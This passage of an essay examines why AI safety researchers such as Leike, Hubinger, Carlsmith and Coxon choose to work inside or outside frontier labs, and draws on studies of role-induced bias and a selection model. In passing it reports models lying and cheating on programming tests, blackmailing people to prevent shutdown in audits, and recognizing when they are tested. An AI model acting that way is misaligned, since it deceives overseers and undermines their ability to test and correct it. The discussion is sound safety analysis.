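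Outsiders' influence is harder to trace. MIRI had warned about extinction for two decades before lab employees wrote their letter, and some of the signatories may have first encountered the idea in its writings or in arguments derived from them. Nobody can say how much of the change in 2026 was due to MIRI's influence and how much to the incidents. But outsiders have one clear advantage. They can ask for laws that would ruin the labs' business without losing their own jobs. In Fortune (2026), a researcher named Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and people who work at a lab are still subject to both.

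A lab that tries to lead by example can also make the race worse. Anthropic hopes that its responsible practices will spread to competitors, which it calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company is also racing to superintelligence, and so encourages others to copy the racing along with the practices. He thinks that spreading the practices doesn't make up for encouraging the race, because even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what is needed.

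A pessimist might do the most good at the lab she trusts least, if she accepts an argument made in January 2025 by Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research. He argued that even ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the danger at a company that was rushing and cared little about misalignment, partly by gathering evidence that would strengthen the political will to act. He thought one more such person would add much less at Anthropic, which already had many.

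## Do researchers' stated estimates match where they work?

If Shlegeris is right, a researcher who is very worried about AI may do the most good at a reckless company. Under a rule based only on risk estimates, she would work elsewhere, and the labs would be left to people who see little danger. Several researchers have published both their views on the danger and their reasons for taking or leaving a job, so we can compare this rule, and the one based on tractability, with their decisions.

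High risk estimates are common among the people who build AI. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. These numbers are rough. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause extinction. A gap of a few percentage points between two researchers is therefore weak evidence that they disagree.

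### An optimist inside and a pessimist outside

Jan Leike's career fits the argument. He spent four years at DeepMind, partly on human feedback training, and joined OpenAI in early 2021. When he gave the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he was co-leading OpenAI's new superalignment team and hoped to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. He and other team members resigned in spring 2024, but he then joined Anthropic, another frontier lab.

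Leike was more optimistic about alignment than ever when he wrote *Alignment is not solved*, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Earlier that year, he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo, because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on programming tests. Anthropic's best measure of alignment is an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to make a model misbehave and another judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a lot on this measure within six months, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Simple additions to the training data had nearly eliminated some serious misbehavior, such as blackmailing people to prevent a shutdown.

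A model might do well on such an audit because it recognizes the test. Leike's best guess is that this explains little of the improvement. Anthropic had removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 better at recognizing tests, and the final model was less aware of being tested and better behaved.

He does not claim to know how to align superintelligence. His colleagues made little progress in 2025 on tasks where good answers are hard to recognize. He plans to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it more than they trust themselves. People could check such a model's work because alignment research is their own field. He argues that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, a model with their abilities could too. He warns that there may not be much time for this, since AI systems are also starting to automate capabilities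 research.

This plan makes access to the best models very valuable. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. But outsiders can buy many of the same tools, so the poll doesn't show how useful it is to work at the lab. Leike also gives no risk estimate. Someone could share his view that alignment looks solvable and still expect a catastrophe because they think the companies won't leave enough time to solve it.

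Nate Soares of MIRI, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, has lost hope in technical alignment work and wants a worldwide halt. His risk estimate and his pessimism about technical work would each keep him out of a lab, so we can't tell from his choice which one matters. To find out, we need to look at people who have high risk estimates but still see a use for technical work.

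### Double-digit risk and a job at Anthropic

Carlsmith, whose risk estimate was in double digits, thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In the best plan he knows, people either get lucky and need no major scientific advance, or get weaker AI systems to make the advance. Those systems might be unreliable or might secretly work against their users, and they would have to do the research quickly, under commercial and political pressure. Spending much of the previous year writing up this plan made him more pessimistic. Leike is far more hopeful about a similar plan, but the two ended up at the same company.

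He didn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justified building it with current knowledge. The only defense he thought viable was that someone else might build it anyway. He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, partly because he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. He said a fair comparison would have to include what all of Anthropic's employees would do instead.

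Much of his case for going was about one job. Anthropic wanted help with the document that describes the character and behavior it intends Claude to have, and he thought his background in philosophy suited him to it. He took seriously the objection that the greatest danger comes from AI systems that disobey such a document, since getting a model to follow a rule against taking over the world is much harder than writing the rule. He still thought the job was worth trying, and expected to learn a lot from seeing frontier development firsthand after years of writing about it.

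He also negotiated how freely he could write. Anthropic must approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there, but he can publish on other subjects without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would regard serious interference with his writing as a strong reason to leave.

In the break-even formula, Carlsmith had an unusually high b for this job, and he thought he could help with capability restraint from inside the lab. His hopes for alignment were modest, but the lab job could look better to him than the alternatives even without Leike's optimism.

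Holden Karnofsky also joined Anthropic with a high risk estimate. In the summer of 2025 he said that humanity was handling AGI's arrival about as badly as possible, and gave roughly even odds that things would go well if it stayed this reckless. He thinks a frontier company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. Even odds are a good reason to work on the problem, but his reasons for doing so at a frontier company are about what such a company can do.

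### Why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, writing that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent. In his posts, quoted more fully in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he considered the risk from present models low and worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. He stayed at Anthropic, which he thought was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

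Coxon and Hubinger had very similar fears but made opposite choices, so their risk estimates can't have decided the matter alone. Their jobs were also very different. Hubinger studied how models go wrong. Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His work made models more capable, and 80,000 Hours thinks this kind of work probably contributes most to acceleration.

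Suppose a pretraining researcher does no safety research and speeds up capabilities ten times as much as a safety researcher does. Under the invented numbers from the break-even formula, the job then does harm of 10 in a million in workable worlds and 20 in a million in near-hopeless ones. For researcher B, who gave those worlds probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, the expected harm is 13 in a million. The outside job would do an expected 2.6 in a million of good, and a safety job at the same lab 5.7. Moving from pretraining to the outside job would therefore give B more than four fifths of the improvement that moving to the safety job would.

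The more pessimistic researcher A should also leave pretraining, but would do more good outside the lab than on its safety team. Apart from the pay, skills and influence it offers, the job would appeal only to someone so confident of being in an easy world that the benefits of faster progress outweighed the danger. Coxon's resignation from pretraining is therefore consistent with a wide range of beliefs about alignment.

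Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and also considered a safety role at Anthropic, but that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". Before leaving, he talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who researches AI safety, and Kokotajlo reportedly told him that quitting was right. Coxon may have objected to the safety role because he thought such work helps the race continue, which would be an argument about consequences. He may also have meant that taking part was wrong even if his own work did some good.

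He objected more to the pressure on the company than to anything he had seen it do. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He was also alarmed that models now routinely recognized when someone was testing them. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes a similar point, noting that his resignation post called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure rather than fake.

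By November, Coxon had given a reason much closer to the tractability argument. In The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he said he would ideally do safety research but thought there was not enough time. He expected that AI systems building their successors could do decades of research in months and lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. He thought only political action would slow the companies down, and he wanted Anthropic to refuse to automate AI development in this way.

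He planned to work for a nonprofit. The Standard's English report mentions AI safety research as a possibility, which is odd after his remark about time. The French version, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), instead mentions foresight research, the study of how the future might go. Either way, he had moved closer to the pessimist in the argument, who leaves because technical work will come too late but politics might still help.

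Hubinger has more hope for technical research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he was somewhat skeptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. He listed research that could help, such as examining a model's internal workings and deliberately building misaligned models to test remedies on. He thought such models could also provide evidence to persuade the rest of the world to invest more in the problem. Like Leike, he wants AI systems to eventually do much of the alignment research. But he thinks people must work on the hard parts now, partly because they may have to align the automated researcher before it can help.

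Early in 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 5 to 10 percent from pretraining and 10 to 15 percent from later training that accidentally selects a misaligned character. He put it at 20 to 25 percent for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which reward a model for gathering money and influence. By November 2025, he had lowered the pretraining figure to 1 to 5 percent. He still worried most about long tasks, and thought companies had done little of that training so far.

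A few years earlier, Hubinger had moved in the opposite direction from Coxon, leaving MIRI for Anthropic. He said at the time that the move did not reflect any particular change in his beliefs about AI safety, so those beliefs alone can't explain why he moved. He expected to do better research closer to current models, and accepted that Anthropic's capabilities work did harm by increasing competition between labs.

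He gave another reason, which reverses the simple rule about risk. Because his risk estimate was on the pessimistic side, he thought high-variance bets often made sense, such as building the most advanced models in order to study their safety. Suppose a bet is equally likely to double or halve the odds of success. If the chance of success starts at 10 percent, it becomes either 18 or 5 percent, an average of almost 12. If it starts at 90 percent, it becomes either 95 or 82 percent, an average of 88. On the logistic curve, such a bet therefore raises the expected chance of success for people who think success is unlikely and lowers it for people who think it is likely.

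The bet breaks even when the chance of success is 50 percent. Hubinger's three figures from early 2024 add up to a risk of at most 35 to 50 percent, so by then the bet would have been favorable only if he saw other substantial dangers or thought Anthropic was more likely to improve the odds than to worsen them.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also responded to Coxon and stayed. He thinks AI could cause extinction within a few years, that current methods can only nudge models towards better behavior, and that more senior lab employees tend to be more worried. He wrote that the plan, so far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He had signed the July letter on pacing AI development, and he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less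 likely. He gives no number for the risk or for his chance of helping, so readers can't tell how large a chance he would need to justify the job.

Coxon's resignation probably did more for restraint than most outside jobs would have. His post reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with his concerns, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Forlini (2026) complained that the post didn't tell people what to do about the danger. The amount of attention surprised Coxon, and much of it came from his having worked at the labs. But the warning also became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it, according to Axios, and his support carried weight because he still ran a safety team at the company.

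### Is it wrong to work for a harmful institution?

Coxon's word "complicit" raises a question that can't be settled with the break-even formula, because a job may do more good than harm and still involve a person in something she should have no part in.

Carlsmith writes in a footnote that a new employee tends to strengthen whatever her employer is already doing, so if the employer does harm, she should expect to add to it. Her own work might do enough good to outweigh that harm, but she should judge her case individually, allow for bias, and consider traditional rules of thumb. Even if the good outweighs the harm, he thinks she still has to ask whether taking the job is morally permissible. It might break a moral rule that applies whatever the consequences. It might also be a bad policy if many people reason as she does and would do better to refuse together.

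He doesn't try to settle these questions in detail. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows are right to work where they do, including Hubinger at Anthropic and others at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful. If the intuition is reliable, an institution can do harm overall without every job there being wrong. An intuition about people he knows and respects is weak evidence, but he draws only this limited conclusion from it.

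He also considers whether Anthropic should shut down on its own. One argument for this is that if all the companies reasoned alike, each should follow the policy it would want them all to follow, and stop. He replies that some of them apparently intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic isn't deciding for them too. A safety researcher can't dismiss the argument so easily, because the people most likely to reason as she does are other worried researchers. If they all refused, the effect could be much larger than if she alone did.

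A reader of *Alignment is not solved* compared the companies' situation to a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist with a family to support, is short of work. An older colleague tells him about a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. Someone who counts only consequences would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's integrity, the connection between what he does and the convictions he lives by.

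George's position is closer to Coxon's in pretraining than to Hubinger's in alignment science. George could do good in the weapons laboratory only by being worse at the job than the person who would replace him, whereas a safety researcher hopes to do good by being better at hers. Williams's objection could still apply to her if she thinks her employer should not be building superintelligence at all, because she would spend her working life helping an organization whose main project she condemns.

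For someone with this kind of moral objection, the size of the risk may matter again. Few people would think it wrong to work on a product with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, so the objection must apply only above some higher level of risk. Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith all put the risk far above what most people would accept from a private company. If they disagree about whether a safety job at Anthropic is permissible, it is probably because their moral views about taking part differ.

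### Hope and low estimates outside the labs

Some researchers with fairly low risk estimates don't work at a lab. In AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 1 to 10 percent. Hubinger put it above 10 percent within a decade. Hilton was on the theory team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, while Hubinger works at a frontier lab. A rule based on risk estimates would place Hilton at the lab and Hubinger outside it. As a theorist, Hilton may have lost little by working outside a lab, whatever the level of risk.

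The rule based on tractability has exceptions too. Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, a safety group outside the labs, thinks the level of risk depends heavily on how hard people try. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he believes political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety work could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. Part of that effort is political, and some of the technical work can happen outside the labs, so his optimism is not necessarily a reason to join one.

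### Which beliefs explain the choices?

| Researcher | Workplace | Risk estimate | View of tractability | How the work should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Anthropic | no number | looks increasingly solvable | build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher |
| Hubinger | Anthropic | over 10% within ten years | hard, but research could help | study failures early and provide evidence of danger |
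| Carlsmith | Anthropic | double digits | best plan not nearly good enough | help design Claude's character |
| Karnofsky | Anthropic | roughly 50% | extra effort could matter a lot | develop measures that others can adopt |
| Marks | Anthropic | no number | no robust method yet | safety research |
| Greenblatt | Redwood Research | 7% with a very strong effort | depends heavily on effort | safety work and international coordination |
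| Coxon | left Anthropic | no number, but possible by 2030 | too little time | political action to slow the companies |
| Soares | MIRI | very high | near-hopeless at present | worldwide halt |

These researchers' risk estimates don't explain well where they work. Estimates from the people at Anthropic who give numbers range from just over 10 percent to about 50 percent. Hilton's is below that range, and Soares's is far above it. Their views on how tractable the problem is explain their choices better. Soares and Coxon, who see the least hope in technical work, are both outside the labs and favor political action. Nobody in this group who works at a lab describes alignment as nearly hopeless, although Carlsmith comes closest.

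Greenblatt's case shows that optimism about alignment is a less reliable guide to where a researcher works, because an optimist will still take a lab job only if it beats her best outside offer. Finding a job that suited him seems to have mattered more to Carlsmith than confidence in alignment. Hubinger made his choice because of access to current models, and his beliefs had not changed. A moral limit may best explain why Coxon turned down safety work at Anthropic, though his later remarks about time would also explain it.

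This judgement depends partly on how one interprets the researchers' words, since none of them has published a workable share. Marks and Coxon agree that nobody can reliably align advanced AI, and a reader could easily call Marks an optimist only because he stayed. All of them explained their choices after making them or while defending them in public. Carlsmith showed his post to the communications staff of his old and new employers before publishing it, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself.

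Eight people can't represent a field of thousands, especially since most of the eight are known for speaking out about the danger. Researchers who think AI is safe have less reason to explain why they work at a lab, and many who leave say nothing. Six of the eight work or have worked at Anthropic, which attracts people who are worried about AI. According to Nolan, Coxon wrote in his resignation post that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. If he is right, low risk estimates may be much more common at other labs than at Anthropic, and a survey of the whole industry could find a stronger link between people's risk estimates and where they work.

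## Does the estimate lead to the job, or the job to the estimate?

Suppose an industry-wide survey did find that researchers in the labs were much more hopeful about alignment than researchers outside. That would fit step 6 of the argument, in which people choose jobs that suit their beliefs. But the same gap could appear if people took jobs for other reasons and then adopted their colleagues' beliefs, or if organizations hired people who agreed with them and lost those who didn't.

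### Three histories behind one survey

Imagine 200 safety researchers, 100 in labs and 100 outside. A survey finds 70 optimists in the labs and 30 outside. Each of these histories would produce that result:

| Explanation | How it began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| People choose jobs to fit their beliefs | 100 optimists and 100 pessimists enter the field | 70 of the optimists and 30 of the pessimists choose labs |
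| Jobs change beliefs | 50 optimists and 50 pessimists start work in each place | 20 pessimists in labs become optimists, and 20 optimists outside become pessimists |
| Organizations keep those who agree | 70 optimists and 70 pessimists start work in each place | 40 pessimists leave the labs, 40 optimists leave the outside groups, and all 80 leave the field |

The survey records only what researchers believe at the end, so it can't show whether they chose jobs based on their beliefs, their jobs changed their beliefs, or organizations kept those who agreed. The pattern supports step 6 only in the first case. In the second, the researchers' opinions had no effect on where they went. In the third, nobody changed their mind, but employers decided who stayed.

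Employers can also select candidates by their views on risk. A group campaigning for a worldwide halt is unlikely to employ someone who thinks alignment is going well, and a lab may be wary of a candidate who thinks it should close. An organization can do this without being biased, since it has good reason to want staff who believe in its work. But if hiring decisions explain most of the link between researchers' estimates and their jobs, researchers' own reasoning about where they could do the most good explains less of it.

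The same difficulty arises in research on lawyers. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American attorneys how likely they were to achieve their minimum goal in a case set for trial, and later compared the answers with the results. The attorneys were overconfident on the whole. But Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, notes that evidence of this kind is problematic because lawyers partly choose which side to work for. Representing a client may lead an attorney to think highly of his case, but she may also have agreed to represent him because she already did.

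### How a job could change a belief

Money is the most obvious way a job might influence a risk estimate. Lab employees usually receive equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them, which could lose most of its value if the company stopped developing AI. This gives them a reason to hope that stopping is unnecessary, and that hope may affect how they judge the evidence. Carlsmith pointed out that equity could also do harm without affecting anyone's judgement, because an employee might see the danger clearly and still prefer what was good for her shares. A survey would not detect this effect even if she answered honestly.

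Colleagues may influence a researcher's risk estimate more than money does. Someone who spends every day with optimists hears their arguments more often than the replies, and may not want to keep objecting. 80,000 Hours takes this influence seriously but thinks a newcomer is unlikely to reverse her views completely, because the leading companies seem at least somewhat concerned about the dangers of AI.

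She may also want to believe that her work does good. If she has spent five years on alignment research at a lab, it would be painful to conclude that the research did nothing for safety and helped the company build dangerous systems sooner. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, describe how people who can't undo what they have done often revise their beliefs to match it.

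But she may become more hopeful because she has seen good evidence, such as the audit results that encouraged Leike. Employees who see results before the public does should change their estimates first, whether the results are encouraging or alarming. In a survey, this learning would look the same as the influence of pay or colleagues. But if the lab publishes its evidence, outsiders who trust it should change their minds too, while reading about an employee's shares gives them no reason to.

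Staff at pessimistic organizations face similar pressures. Their salaries come from donors who think the danger is urgent, and their standing may also depend on warning of it. Soares and Yudkowsky called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it would embarrass either of them to announce that somebody could probably build superhuman AI safely. Someone who has spent years campaigning for a halt may also find it hard to accept that researchers could have solved the problem without one.

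The financial incentives differ, however. A lab employee who becomes a pessimist may have to give up a high salary and any equity she hasn't yet earned. A machine-learning researcher at a nonprofit who becomes an optimist could probably get a large raise by joining a lab. Reputation and colleagues discourage both of them from changing their minds, but money discourages only the lab employee and, if anything, encourages the nonprofit researcher.

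Outsiders can learn from their work too. MIRI's staff presumably know more than most lab researchers about how legislators react to warnings about extinction. If a year of meetings with legislators makes an employee more hopeful about capability restraint, she has a better reason to stay outside the labs than she had when she joined.

### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

Carlsmith discussed financial incentives when he announced his move to Anthropic, and commenters argued about them at length. One critic asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The critic argued that someone whose job involves judging whether a model is safe should make sure he won't lose a fortune if he decides it isn't. Carlsmith already owned shares in other AI companies, but the critic thought Anthropic equity was a much more serious conflict of interest because staff have more influence over their own company's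 value.

An Anthropic employee who held equity replied that his shares made little difference to his decisions. He couldn't remember ever thinking about them when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. He had considered committing all of them to charity, mainly so that the company would have at least one employee whom nobody could suspect of financial bias. He did not expect doing so to improve his judgement much.

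Another commenter answered that people don't know everything that influences their decisions, so never having thought about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee agreed that outsiders should find this plausible. He said he was biased in many other ways, by his social circle, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being in the know. He was confident that equity accounted for only a tiny part of his bias, but he didn't expect readers to take his word for it.

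A second employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity, up to the limit that Anthropic would match. He said the company added three dollars for each dollar given by early employees, and one dollar for each dollar given by later employees. Such a pledge reduces what an employee personally gains if the company does well. But if he cares about the charities, he still has a reason to want the shares to rise, and with a three-to-one match the charities receive four times what he gives. So donating equity protects better against greed than against wishful thinking about the company.

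Some commenters thought having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing probably distorts judgement more than equity does. One concluded that Carlsmith should refuse the equity and also have an explicit plan for dealing with his colleagues' influence. This commenter thought pessimists needed such a plan too, but was willing to hold employees of a company that might destroy the world to a higher standard.

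Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the equity for now, partly to donate some of it and partly for personal reasons such as security, freedom and perhaps having children. He noted that a salary alone can also bias employees, since they may not want to risk it by annoying their managers. He was unsure what the general rule should be. Labs could replace safety staff's equity with the same amount in cash, but if staff simply gave up their equity, their jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs and might attract fewer good researchers.

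Introspection can't settle this argument, because a biased employee and an unbiased one could both sincerely report that they never think about their shares. Researchers can, however, assign people to sides at random and test whether taking a side changes their beliefs.

### When chance decides which side people take

If a coin flip decides which side people are on, the two groups should have the same average beliefs beforehand, so any systematic difference that appears afterward must come from being on a side.

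The best test outside a laboratory is *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), which studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. Debaters learn the topic and their randomly chosen side, then have 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research. The researchers surveyed them just before and just after the debate, on 19 topics such as freedom of movement in the European Union.

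In the surveys, debaters estimated the probability of factual statements that would each help one side if true. They also estimated the chance that the proposition, the side arguing for the motion, would win most of the debates on the same topic in other rooms, and they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the topic. Debaters could win cash prizes for accurate estimates, so they had a reason to report what they really believed.

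| What the survey measured | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that the proposition would win elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Charity choice, on a scale from −4 to 4 | 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero | 0.20 |

Before the debate, the gaps in factual belief and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't reliably reduce either gap, although debaters could name more opposing arguments afterwards. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. The gap in factual beliefs was only about half as large among more experienced debaters, but their confidence was no less biased. In the online competitions, 80 percent of the shift in factual beliefs remained the next day,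 after at least one debate on another topic.

Schwardmann and colleagues think debaters persuade themselves partly by coming up with more arguments for their own side and not correcting for this. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side also received higher scores, so believing one's own case may be useful. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people became more confident that they had done well on a test when they learned they could earn money by persuading others that they had.

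Laboratory studies of bargaining have found larger effects. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 experiment in which pairs of people negotiated over a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony, guessed what a judge had awarded and said what they thought was fair. Some learned which party they represented before reading the testimony, and others only after making their guesses.

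Learning their roles before reading widened the disagreement within pairs by about one standard deviation, both about the judge's award and about fairness. The difference was so large partly because the people who read first had no side to favor while reading. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and got broadly similar results, but with effects about half as large. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude from this line of work that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. If so, a researcher who studies the evidence on alignment before joining a lab or a campaign may be better protected from it than one who first studies the evidence at work.

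Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that bargainers' judgements became more self-serving when they had more background information, and that they remembered it selectively. So although lab employees see evidence that outsiders don't, their extra knowledge doesn't necessarily make them less biased.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias, using the same lawsuit and 98 business students. In ordinary pairs, the motorcyclist's side expected the judge to award, on average, $21,783 more than the driver's side expected. When the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to $4,676, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. In earlier work, telling people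 about the bias had made no difference, because they expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. This is a good reason not to rely on the Anthropic employee's confidence about his equity, or on a pessimist's confidence that her funding doesn't affect her.

### How much this says about AI researchers

Debaters and law students are trying to win, while most safety researchers spend their time on experiments and may never have to defend their employer. The results should apply more directly to a lab's lobbyists and to people who campaign for a halt, since both argue for one side as part of their jobs.

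But an employer can affect people's judgement even when they don't have to argue its case. Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting problems. They told half to imagine working for the company whose accounts they were judging, and the other half to imagine working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time, and the second group 21 percent. The groups differed even though the auditors never met a client and had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". A safety researcher who judges her own employer's models has a much closer relationship with the company than these auditors did, but one experiment with invented cases can't show how much larger the effect would be.

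The effects in the debating study are also small compared with the disagreements in AI safety. If a job affected a researcher's workable share as much as a debate affected factual beliefs, two people who would both have said 50 percent might instead say about 46 and 54. The break-even share in the earlier invented example was 46 percent, so a shift of that size could change the choice only for people already close to break-even. Soares and Leike seem to be much further apart, so either they disagreed for other reasons or years in a job have a much larger effect than 15 minutes of preparation.

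There is little evidence on whether the effect grows over time. Spamann randomly assigned 391 law students to act as a lawyer for one side, a lawyer for the other or a judge in a mock Supreme Court argument. Students who represented the government were about 30 percentage points more likely to predict that it would win than students who represented its opponent. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. The gap was almost the same for a class that had known its roles for five days as for classes that had known them for less than an hour. But five days is very short compared with a career, and the classes differed in other ways.

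The feedback also differs, because accurate debaters could win money within days, while nobody will pay a safety researcher for having the right probability of extinction. But she may have thought about the question for years before applying, whereas most of the debaters had probably never considered the facts they were judging.

Nobody in the experiments could choose a side, which made it possible to measure the effect of having one. For the same reason, the experiments can't show how many researchers choose jobs that fit what they already believe. They make it likely that jobs have some effect on beliefs, but people may also choose jobs based on their beliefs, and that effect could be much larger.

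### What would tell the explanations apart

To separate the explanations, somebody would have to follow individual researchers over time. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Evidence | People choose jobs to fit beliefs | Jobs change beliefs | Organizations hire and keep those who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates before and after joining | recruits already differ and change little | recruits start out alike, then diverge | individuals change little, but those who disagree get no offer or leave |
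| People who declined a lab's offer | already more pessimistic than those who accepted | similar at first, then diverge | similar to those who accepted, but more hopeful than rejected applicants |
| Length of stay | no trend | each person moves towards her colleagues | the average moves, but individuals don't |
| Size of equity | no effect beyond beliefs held at joining | larger holdings produce more hope, if money is the cause | no effect beyond beliefs held at joining |
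| Views after leaving | unchanged | drift back, unless the cause was evidence | leavers already disagreed while they worked there |

Recording researchers' estimates before and after they join a lab would be the most useful test, but it needs a comparison group. If lab staff became 10 percentage points more hopeful in a year when researchers outside became 8 points more hopeful, most of the change probably came from public news. Only the other 2 points could be due to the job, and even those might reflect evidence that only insiders had seen.

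Forecasts could help separate learning from bias. Researchers inside and outside the labs could predict results that will be known within a year, such as how often the next models will deceive their users in a standard test. If insiders predicted more accurately, their greater optimism would be easier to trust. If they were consistently too hopeful about their own company's models but not about a competitor's, that would suggest bias. It would also suggest bias if outsiders were consistently too gloomy. These tests would not settle who is right about systems far more capable than people, because nobody can check forecasts about such systems yet.

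People who joined a lab can be compared with people who wanted to accept an offer but couldn't, for example because they were refused a visa or the lab froze hiring. If the second group's estimates stayed the same while similar people who joined became more hopeful, the job would be the likely cause. People who turned the lab down are a worse comparison, because whatever made them decline may also affect how their views change later.

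Equity's effect on risk estimates is hard to study because a lab's value tends to rise when its models improve, and better models may also be evidence about alignment. A more informative study would compare people who do similar work and see the same results but have very different amounts of equity, perhaps because some joined a year earlier.

The views people hold after leaving a lab are the weakest evidence. Many people leave because they have changed their minds, so they don't represent the staff who stay. Former employees who still hold a lab's opinions may have learned something there, but keeping those opinions doesn't prove it, since the debaters' beliefs also remained shifted a day after their debates. Former employees also may not be free to speak. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred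 them from criticizing the company or admitting that they had signed.

No published study appears to have followed AI researchers' estimates through a change of job, compared people who accepted and declined lab offers, or related estimates to equity. Surveys like the one AI Impacts ran in 2022 record what a group believes at one time. The other evidence is anecdotal and mixed. Coxon spent more than three years at two labs and left very frightened. Marks has the impression that senior lab employees tend to be more worried. One would expect the opposite if labs made people steadily more hopeful, but senior employees may have joined when the field attracted more worried people.

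Carlsmith published many of his main views before he joined Anthropic, and wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought the typical person there was. He planned to keep talking to people with other views, but he wouldn't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since they might be right. If his views do move closer, readers can compare his new reasons with his old ones. Most researchers have no such record, although it would take only an hour or so to write down an estimate, the reasons for it and the best arguments against it before accepting a job.

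## Can each researcher choose rationally and the sorting still mislead?

Even if jobs never changed anyone's beliefs, a lab's staff could be more hopeful about alignment than the evidence warrants. Everyone makes some error in weighing such uncertain evidence, and people who err by being too hopeful are more likely to take a lab job.

### Optimism from selection alone

Suppose 1,000 researchers each estimate the workable share. If they pooled their evidence and reasoned well from it, they would arrive at 0.40. Working separately, they produce estimates that are normally distributed around an average of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so about two thirds fall between 0.25 and 0.55. The researchers all have the same talents and accept the invented numbers from the break-even formula, so each joins a lab if her estimate is above 0.46.

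About 34 percent of the researchers join. The average risk estimate is 0.56 among those who join and 0.32 among those who stay out, a gap of 24 percentage points, even though neither pay nor colleagues influenced anyone. But at the pooled estimate of 0.40, the outside job was better for everyone, so none of them should have joined.

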